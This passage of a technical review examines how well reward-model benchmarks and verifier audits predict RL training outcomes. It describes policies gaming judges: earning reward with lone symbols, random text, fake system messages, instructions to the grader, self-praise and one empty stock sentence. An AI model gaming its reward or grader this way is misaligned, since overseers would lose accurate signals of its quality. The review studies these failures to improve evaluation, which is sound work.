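RewardBench used the first design for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, the rewritten ones averaged 407, and the incorrect responses were longer than both. A judge could therefore score well by preferring short answers, without recognising correct mathematics. Some of the weak correlations in this literature reflect faults like this in the audit set, which a developer can fix.

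Benchmarks that predicted $\gamma$ better did not always predict training results better. $\gamma$ itself explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But one benchmark had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ and only 0.74 with PPO results, while another design's $r^2$ with PPO results exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing benchmarks to predict $\gamma$ alone.

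### A test with human votes

Both experiments used an automated measure in place of human judgement. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people vote on the trained policies instead. Their benchmark contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from the same model, so a judge has to distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar style.

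In their companion post, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues describe an experiment with nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked preferred responses from this pool. The researchers then trained Llama on each reward model's choices using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons of language models, cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies. The researchers report that a reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences was the best predictor of these votes. How well it ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the votes.

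Accuracy predicted training results even better when they gave more weight to the categories of prompt, such as mathematics or coding, on which a judge did worst. The correlation peaked at 0.80. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one category, even if the judge's average accuracy is high. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.29 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations they calculated. Among the best reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results.

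The outcomes were also close together. The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, each with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the untrained model scored 1178. Because DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, the judges scored only the starting policy's responses. The experiment therefore tests how well each judge selects among those responses, which is closer to best-of-N than to PPO.

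### Good for best-of-N, bad for PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, so that it would not overlap with the tests of the finished policies. They used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on these tests.

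For the PPO experiments, the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, was trained against each of 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, so a higher benchmark score within that range brought little or no improvement. The benchmark did identify the worst reward models. Three that were deliberately trained on flipped preferences scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

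The remaining five reward models did not match either the policy's base model or its training prompts. Three were built on a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, between 69.5 and 72.6, and the best results in best-of-N selection, but the policies trained with them averaged 54.5 to 56.4, little better than before training. The other two shared the policy's base model, but their preference data used different prompts from the PPO run. Policies trained with these two averaged 57.0 and 58.5.

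Malik and colleagues do not give a correlation for PPO, but their published scores are enough to calculate one. It depends heavily on which reward models it includes:

| Reward models | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 14, leaving out the deliberately bad ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| 9, also leaving out the mismatched ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |

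The −0.26 figure means little because it covers nine policies that differ by barely a point. The change from 0.72 to −0.72 matters more, because developers rarely consider a reward model trained on flipped labels. Among the plausible candidates here, the one with the highest benchmark score produced the worst policy.

A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap for the models built on Llama Instruct. Five mismatched judges and one starting policy are too few to show how general the problem is. Still, the mismatch was strikingly small, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

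The PPO results could also hide differences in how much exploitation the nine good judges allow later in training. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) from several runs with different settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed into exploitation would be scored at its peak.

### Why an accurate judge can slow training

The distances between a judge's scores also affect training, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

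In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable parameter, and its probability rises with that parameter. Leaving aside any KL penalty, training pushes the parameter for response $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose that the judge gives almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. For these responses, the bracket is close to zero. For a response the policy rarely writes, the bracket may be large, but $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Every parameter therefore moves slowly.

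Razin and colleagues prove that when the variance of the judge's scores is low, the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score.

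An accurate judge can still give scores with low variance. In the extreme case, training with a perfectly accurate judge can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, while training with a judge that misranks almost every pair improves it quickly because that judge scores one good response far above all the others. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, as GRPO does, should offset much of the slowdown from low variance, but the theorem does not cover that step, and the main experiments used RLOO, which omits it.

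The experiments used five reward models trained on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy, Pythia-2.8B, and responses from other models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold label. The experiments also included a sixth judge, made by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. All the judges' scores were put on a common overall scale.

| Share of the judge's training prompts with responses from the starting policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
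|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| None (compressed gold label) | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate judge raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Early in training, one imperfect judge raised true reward faster than the gold label, whose variance was only 0.26.

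The negative correlations depend partly on the artificial sixth judge. Among the other five, judges with lower variance on the starting policy's responses are also less accurate on them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But accuracy on other models' responses, which most public benchmarks measure, ranks these five in almost the opposite order. Wen and colleagues found no such problem, perhaps because their judges differed only in label noise.

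High variance in a judge's scores speeds up training towards whatever the judge rewards, including its errors. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting policy. The scores it gave during training rose the most, but true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy, so no single ranking of judges could have been right for all of them. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect judge than with the gold label, and sometimes fell.

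### Weighting errors by the harm they do

If an error's effect depends on the policy, a benchmark could give more weight to the errors that matter for that policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which errors those are for a simplified policy and exact updates. An incorrect score below the policy's starting average usually does no harm, because training moves the policy away from that response anyway, but it matters if the response is one of the best.

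Some scoring errors even help training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes an excellent one. Training on accurate scores can first concentrate the policy on the mediocre response, and the policy can then take arbitrarily long to move away from it. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay, but the error lowers the judge's ranking accuracy.

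They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have a negligible effect. At first sight, this conflicts with the earlier example in which a flaw in one response in a million took over the policy. The difference is training time. To keep the two policies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, the proof requires the overrated responses to start with a probability of at most

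$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error and $B$ bounds the size of the features that describe a response. With $B$ and $\Delta$ both 1 and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the condition allows about one response in a million up to time 1, but only one in 24 billion up to time 2. Rare errors can therefore be harmless in a short run without being harmless in a long one.

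Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by its expected harm to the policy in question. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a more successful correction for generative reward models, which write out a rationale before choosing a response. Accuracy alone predicted training results poorly. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, a score based on both accuracy and a check of the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with training results. A judge can choose the better response for an irrelevant reason, such as its length, and checking the rationale can reveal this.

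Results in specialised fields are mixed. In counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) found rank correlations with best-of-N results of 0.70 for a benchmark designed for the field and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It measured quality by how closely the selected responses resembled a counsellor's. For judges of personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and the best had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The same benchmark scored above 0.9 on NDCG, another measure of ranking agreement. But the other two scored about 0.66 to 0.70 on NDCG with rank correlations below 0.15, so a high NDCG is weak evidence that a benchmark predicts these results well.

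### One score for many flaws

Experiments of this design can show how well a benchmark ranks judges by overall usefulness. Current evidence gives developers good reason to consult a benchmark like RewardBench 2 when choosing a judge for best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark can rule out very poor judges, but developers also have to consider how the judge scores responses from the policy being trained.

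The design cannot show which bias a policy will exploit. A judge that overrates long answers can have the same score as one that overrates agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues removed most of one reward model's length bias with little effect on its benchmark score. More detailed statistics from the same responses would not necessarily help, because by Theorem 3.9 the same statistics are compatible with different outcomes for different starting policies.

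The outcome measures also don't show which flaws a policy has. An average over nine tests, or a share of human votes, can fall because the policy has started padding its answers or because it has stopped expressing uncertainty. It can also rise while one of these problems gets worse, if the policy improves enough elsewhere. Forecasting which flaw a policy will exploit, and checking that forecast, requires measuring each flaw separately before training and counting how often the policy shows each one afterwards.

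## Verifiers whose audits gave the wrong forecast

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, audited ten model-based verifiers on mathematics problems and trained policies against four of them. Fine-tuning had made one of the four more accurate. The policy that trained against it learned to earn rewards with stray symbols and random text, but the policy that trained against the original, less accurate version did not.

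### Accuracy on ordinary answers

The researchers turned to models because rule-based checkers reject too many correct answers. A checker that relies on hand-written rules may not recognise 45° and π/4 as the same angle. To measure the problem, they took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets, collected 8,000 responses from four language models, and had GPT-4o label each response as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 200, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (kappa of 0.93). When three popular checkers accepted an answer from the strongest of the four models, the answer was almost always correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of its correct answers, depending on the checker and dataset.

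Huang and colleagues' solution is a hybrid verifier in which rules grade every answer and a model then grades only those the rules reject. This saves computation and keeps the rules' reliability on easy cases, but it doesn't protect against worthless answers, because the rules reject those and pass them to the model.

The audit for this job used only answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. It measured *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model, had an average precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49. The researchers then collected its verdicts on answers to 1,000 other problems, kept about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on them. Precision rose to 0.73 and recall to 0.62.

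The averages make the tuned verifier look slightly better than it is. On DeepScaleR, the dataset the researchers later used for training, fine-tuning raised recall from 0.50 to 0.58 but barely changed precision (0.70 before, 0.69 after). Precision matters more than recall here because a policy can exploit only false positives. Judging by the precision of a verifier that guessed at random, about 7% of the rejected DeepScaleR answers were correct, which would mean that both versions wrongly accepted roughly 2% of the incorrect ones. A careful reader of this audit would have expected the two verifiers to train similar policies, with perhaps a small advantage for the tuned one.

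### The training runs

For each run, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using 1,024 problems per step and eight responses to each. At every saved checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems and used GPT-4o's grades of those responses as the gold label.

The judge's reward and the gold reward stayed close throughout training with the rules alone, and also with the untuned verifier in the hybrid. With the tuned verifier, they stayed close for about 450 steps, during which the policy generated about 3.7 million responses. The judge's reward then jumped without a matching rise in the gold reward. Accuracy on separate benchmarks fell, and training eventually collapsed.

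Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was a bracket. The verifier accepted it. Its written reasoning treated the bracket as the set {0.3} and a set with one element as equivalent to that element.

The benchmark results show much less of this than the reward curves do. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the policy scored 55.0 with the rules alone, 57.3 with the untuned verifier and 55.6 with the tuned one. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the tuned verifier's score predates the worst of the damage. The gap between the two verifiers nearly disappears in an earlier version of the paper, which graded one answer per problem on the AMC 2023 competition instead of averaging over 32. In that version, the two runs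 averaged 58.3 and 58.1.

Accuracy did not predict the best policy among the unexploited verifiers either. General-Verifier, an existing model fine-tuned for checking answers, had by far the best audit result, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. The policy trained with it scored 57.0, no better than the policy trained with the untuned verifier. Both hybrids still beat the rules by at least 2 points, so the audit correctly showed that the rules rejected too many correct answers and that a model could recover some of the loss.

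Policies also exploited the tuned verifier on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, a second mathematics dataset, the two reward curves separated at step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for training with the rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as physics and finance, the curves separated after about 200 steps. That policy scored 35.9 on a test of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 36.4 before training, while training with the rules alone raised the score to 41.4. The researchers did not repeat the untuned verifier's run on either dataset, so the evidence that it resists exploitation comes from a single run.

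### Probes with worthless answers

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues built a different audit, based partly on what the policy had done. They wrote 13 families of worthless answers and submitted one randomly chosen member of each family for each of 471 problems. These are the acceptance rates for the two versions of the verifier:

| Kind of worthless answer | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
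| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.7% | 32.5% |
| Only punctuation or symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Claim of correctness with an empty justification | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Verdict in look-alike letters | 13.8% | 24.4% |
| Instruction to the grader | 10.0% | 23.4% |
| Verdict planted in the answer | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Verdict in web markup | 13.6% | 15.5% |
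| Single word such as "True" | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Claim of correctness in another language | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Verdict in mathematical markup | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| One phrase repeated | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Average | 12.3% | 18.8% |

If run before training, these probes would have given reason to worry about both verifiers. The tuned verifier did worse than the untuned one on 11 of the 13 families. But the untuned verifier still accepted more than a fifth of the answers in four families, and the policy trained against it exploited none of them.

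The probes did not predict well which flaw the policy would exploit. Fine-tuning weakened the verifier most against fake system messages, raising its acceptance of them from 1.7% to 32.5%, yet these were not among the main exploits. Random characters were a main exploit, although the tuned verifier accepted them only half as often as the untuned one did, and less often than General-Verifier, which accepted them 18.1% of the time. The policies trained with those other two verifiers did not exploit random characters.

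Each rate is an average over a family, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose a verifier always accepts one of six symbols and never accepts the other five. Its rate for the family is 17%, but a policy that finds the right symbol earns a reward every time. Lyu and colleagues later reran both verifiers with a smaller policy. They attribute the difference in exploitation to how often each verifier accepted exact strings, combined with how often the starting policy wrote those strings.

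The two verifiers differed in their prompts as well as in fine-tuning. The untuned one was given the reference answer and the policy's answer but not the question, and its prompt explicitly required it to reject nonsense such as random strings. The tuned one was also given the question, and its prompt had no such requirement. Such differences can matter a great deal, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed the question from a grading prompt. Huang and colleagues did not test the tuned verifier with the untuned one's prompt, so they can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt.

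### A verifier that passed

The probes did agree with training for xVerify-3B, a verifier that outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any family. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it in the same hybrid, the judge's reward never exceeded the gold reward by more than 0.004 at the steps they report. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550, at least as high as with any other verifier on that dataset.

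| Verifier | Precision, recall | Average acceptance of worthless answers | Exploited on DeepScaleR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.68, 0.49 | 12.3% | No |
| Tuned | 0.73, 0.62 | 18.8% | Yes, from about step 450 |
| General-Verifier | 0.90, 0.86 | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.4% | No |

Ranking the verifiers by average acceptance of the probes puts the exploited one first, whereas ranking them by accuracy would have marked the untuned one as the most dangerous. This is only modest evidence in favour of the probes, since a random ranking of four verifiers would also put the right one first a quarter of the time. xVerify's result is more informative than its rank, because if a verifier rejects nearly every worthless answer, training has little to reinforce, however often the policy writes such answers. This holds only for the kinds of answer that the probes include.

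Huang and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to mislead, because an answer can derail the reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because xVerify also had about 190,000 training examples, nearly ten times as many as the tuned verifier.

### How much one run can show

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that several central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. In one of those studies, training against the same judge collapsed with five of ten seeds on the MATH problems. If Huang and colleagues' policy had a 50% chance of exploiting each version of their verifier, one run against each would produce the published contrast a quarter of the time. Results on the two further datasets make a 50% chance unlikely for the tuned verifier, but there are no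 comparable results for the untuned one.

The gold label may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o can accept worthless answers too. Gupta and Joshi put its average false-positive rate at 14.6% on the strings that Zhao and colleagues tested. An exploit that worked on both GPT-4o and the verifier would leave the two reward curves close together. However, large-scale undetected exploitation is unlikely in the runs that looked healthy, because their policies also improved on benchmarks that a rule-based checker graded.

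Accuracy can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Malik and colleagues found something similar for reward models.

### Process reward models and edited solutions

Another kind of judge, the *process reward model*, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) audited two such models and then trained policies against models of the same two types. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score for any step.

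Their static audit, PRM-BiasBench, contains pairs of original and edited solutions. Some edits change only the style, and a good judge should ignore them. Others break the reasoning or its connection to the question, and should lower the score sharply. These are the average changes in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each model:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
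| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models pass the style tests. Qwen looks like the stricter judge of logic because it penalises three of the four damaging edits more heavily. According to the paper's text, Skywork reliably penalises swapped questions and Qwen mostly misses them, but these averages suggest the reverse. Qwen's average for false assumptions combines some scores that it cut almost to zero with many others that it left nearly unchanged.

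A tougher audit gave the same forecast. Tiwari and colleagues used the judges' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when inserted into it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens worked almost as well on solutions to problems from another year. With Qwen, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

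The researchers suggest that taking the lowest step score protects Qwen, because tokens that help one step may hurt another. But a search that ends below its starting point has failed to optimize, so it is only weak evidence that no exploit exists. Each search also used just eight solutions.

### Two judges, two kinds of failure

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small policy, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems. The process reward model's score was the only reward.

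When the policy was trained against Qwen, the judge that had resisted the search for adversarial tokens, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematical claim, so the judge had no error to find. PRM-BiasBench could not have revealed this flaw because it consists of complete solutions with small edits, and none of its eight edits removes the solution. The search could not have revealed it either, because it only added text to solutions that already contained mistakes.

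*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes exploitation of process reward models mainly to summing step scores, and reports that using the minimum instead greatly reduces it. The collapse against Qwen shows that using the minimum is not enough to prevent exploitation. It stops a policy from compensating for a bad step with several good ones, but a response with a single harmless step still gets a high score. *Stop Summation* uses the minimum to assign credit to individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues used it to score whole responses.

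Against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the policy kept writing long, elaborate solutions. Its reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems. To find out what the judge was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but rephrasing cut the trained policy's score to 0.472. The researchers attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style.

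The policy still got almost every training problem wrong, so much of the 57% that remained after rephrasing may reflect flaws that rewording does not remove, rather than better reasoning.

In the static audit, rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. On the trained policy's responses, the drop was about eight times as large. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' argument that a measured bias depends on the audit distribution as well as the judge. The comparison is confounded, however, because the static audit used the larger Skywork model and the training run used the smaller one, which had also been much more vulnerable to the adversarial tokens.

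The setup made exploitation especially likely. A policy of this size can solve almost none of the AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The formula for the ideal policy predicts that exploits take over on problems a policy cannot solve. With easier problems, the same two judges might have produced better policies. The static audit would have given the same results either way, because it used neither the policy nor the training problems.

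## Experiments that plant a known bias in the judge

When a policy exploits an ordinary judge, researchers must then work out which flaw it used and how large that flaw was. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, had to rephrase a trained policy's solutions to estimate how much of its reward came from style. Planting a bias avoids much of this work, because the experimenters choose which feature earns a bonus and how large the bonus is, and the judge's score without the bonus still measures quality. Researchers who study a judge's natural flaws need a substitute for that score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three frontier models from different families, but these may share some of the judge's errors.

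### A clean score plus a bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe CHERRL, a training environment in which the policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is a grade between 0 and 1 that the language model Qwen3.5-27B assigns by following a rubric. The same model, with different instructions, checks each response for one chosen feature, and $b$ is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bias magnitude is therefore $\alpha$.

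The researchers used four kinds of bias. The lexical bias rewards particular wording, such as "empower" in one dataset and closing lines with "feel free" in the other. The tone bias rewards polite or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias rewards claims that the response meets the request, and the format bias rewards a three-part structure. The researchers planted each bias separately in two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions), and trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO in all eight settings.

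In the main experiments, the bonus α was 0.5. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 out of 100, so the bonus for a single stock phrase was roughly ten times as large as that improvement.

Wang and colleagues define onset using two measures. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and the clean score, which equals α times the share of responses that earn the bonus. The other is the feature's prevalence among responses with a biased score of at least 0.99. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for prevalence. For each pair, they found the first step at which both measures passed, and they took the most common of these steps as the onset.

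### Equal bonuses, different outcomes

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
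| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not exploited | |
| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | |

The onsets of exploitation differ by a factor of seven. On health questions the policy exploited the tone bonus first, but on instruction following it never did. An audit that measured only bias magnitude would have given all eight settings the same forecast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features are so rare in those domains that the policy would have needed a longer run to find them, but they don't report how rare the features were.

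The order in which the exploits appeared also predicted their harm poorly. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but did the most harm on both. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training on VerInstruct without a bonus gave a score of 33.3, compared with 27.3 for either the lexical or the format bonus and 23.7 for self-praise. On HealthBench, training without a bonus gave 47.4, compared with 44.4 for the lexical bonus, 43.2 for tone and 36.1 for self-praise.

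A benchmark with its own automated judge could have failed to expose the self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same patterns.

### Features that accompany good answers

To explain the onsets, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with success, defined as a clean score above 0.5. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the ratio is 0.25/0.11, or about 2.25. They calculated the ratio over the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any of the main runs.

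A higher ratio generally went with an earlier onset. A plausible explanation is that if a feature is more common in good responses, training would spread it even without the bonus, and the bonus adds to that rise. If the feature is more common in bad responses, as self-praise was with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, the bonus has to outweigh the clean part of the reward, which works against the feature.

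The ratio orders the three onsets correctly within each dataset, and its rank correlation with onset across all six runs is −0.83. But if the two were unrelated, six runs would still give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time, and the ratio was used to explain the onsets only after the runs were complete. The ratio also comes from the training run itself, so it is closer to a short probe run than to a static audit.

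The clean judge may have biases of its own. If it already favours friendly closings, they will seem to correlate with success, and their total bonus will be larger than 0.5. Two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. This agreement is good but doesn't rule out a modest preference for one of the features.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that manipulated the association directly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" using a mix of helpful, safe responses that repeated the word "AI" and harmful responses that never used it. They then used four public reward models to perform best-of-N selection on the fine-tuned model's responses.

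The researchers also ran a static audit on 1,000 pairs of responses with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without. The four reward models scored the version with the word higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs. Selection still made the word more common with all four, the opposite of what a developer would have expected from the audit. On the policy's own responses, the better answers were the ones that contained the word, so a Skywork reward model gave responses with it an average score of −6.3, compared with −37.4 for those without. This fits the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, in which the direction of change depends on average scores over the starting policy's own responses.

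The judges were right to prefer those responses, so this spread of the keyword is not exploitation in the strict sense. But a developer who wants to know which features will spread has to account for it, and an audit with carefully matched pairs removes its cause, the association between the keyword and better responses.

Hahm and colleagues also weakened the association. When "AI" responses were only slightly better than the others, choosing the best of 16 raised the word's share from 11% to 33%, but the share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. They trained a new reward model on each policy's responses in these comparisons, so the association could affect the results through the judge as well as the policy.

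Another of their experiments separates the two routes. They trained reward models on preference data from the original policy, then used them to train ordinary policies with PPO. The same data had made an earlier reward model favour "AI" in 77% of matched pairs. The word's share rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the policy that linked the word to quality, PPO had raised it from 19% to nearly 100%. The comparison is rough, because the base models differ and the figures for the ordinary policies come from their best checkpoints. Still, it suggests that a biased judge can be enough to spread a feature, and that the starting policy strongly affects how far it spreads.

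### Features that are easy to write

Wang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for what happens after exploitation begins. In five of the six exploited settings, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which spread slowly.

They prompted the untrained Qwen3-4B 300 times for each feature. It produced the words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time, and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. They conclude that a feature spreads more slowly when it is harder for the policy to write.

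This test is an attractive addition to an audit because it takes little compute and a developer could run it before training. The evidence for it is thin, though, because it consists of one slow run matched to one low success rate. The test also doesn't predict whether a policy will exploit a bias. Qwen3-4B could produce the tone almost perfectly on request but never exploited it on VerInstruct. GRPO reinforces what a policy writes unprompted, which may have little to do with what it can write when asked.

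### Changing the size of the bonus

The main runs kept α fixed, so they show that other factors matter, but not how much magnitude itself matters. Wang and colleagues varied α in two of the settings:

| Setting | α | Onset | Step at 20% prevalence | Step at higher prevalence | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 (60%) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
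| HealthBench, lexical | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 (60%) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 (60%) | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 311 (30%) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 311 (30%) | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| VerInstruct, format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 312 (30%) | 0.95 | 1.07 |

On HealthBench, a larger bonus led to earlier exploitation, with diminishing returns. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 made the policy reach the 20% mark 46 steps earlier, and doubling it to 1.0 saved only 13 more steps.

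GRPO's normalisation is one likely reason. *GDPO* (2026) points out that two responses get the same advantages whether they earn 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so the size of a bonus has no effect when nothing else differs. When the clean scores also vary, a larger bonus raises the advantage, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the clean scores of eight responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one response of average quality has the feature. Its advantage is about 1.2 at α = 0.3, 1.6 at 0.5 and 2.2 at 1.0, and no bonus could raise it above 2.5.

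On VerInstruct, the format bias spread at the same pace regardless of the bonus size. Its onset did move, from step 316 to step 262, but this may be an artefact of how the researchers define onset. The reward gap is α times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 requires a third of responses to earn it at α = 0.3 but only a tenth at α = 1.0. The researchers do not mention adjusting the thresholds. The bonus size also affects measured prevalence, because a larger bonus lifts more of the responses with the feature into the high-scoring group. This could account for part of the speed-up on HealthBench.

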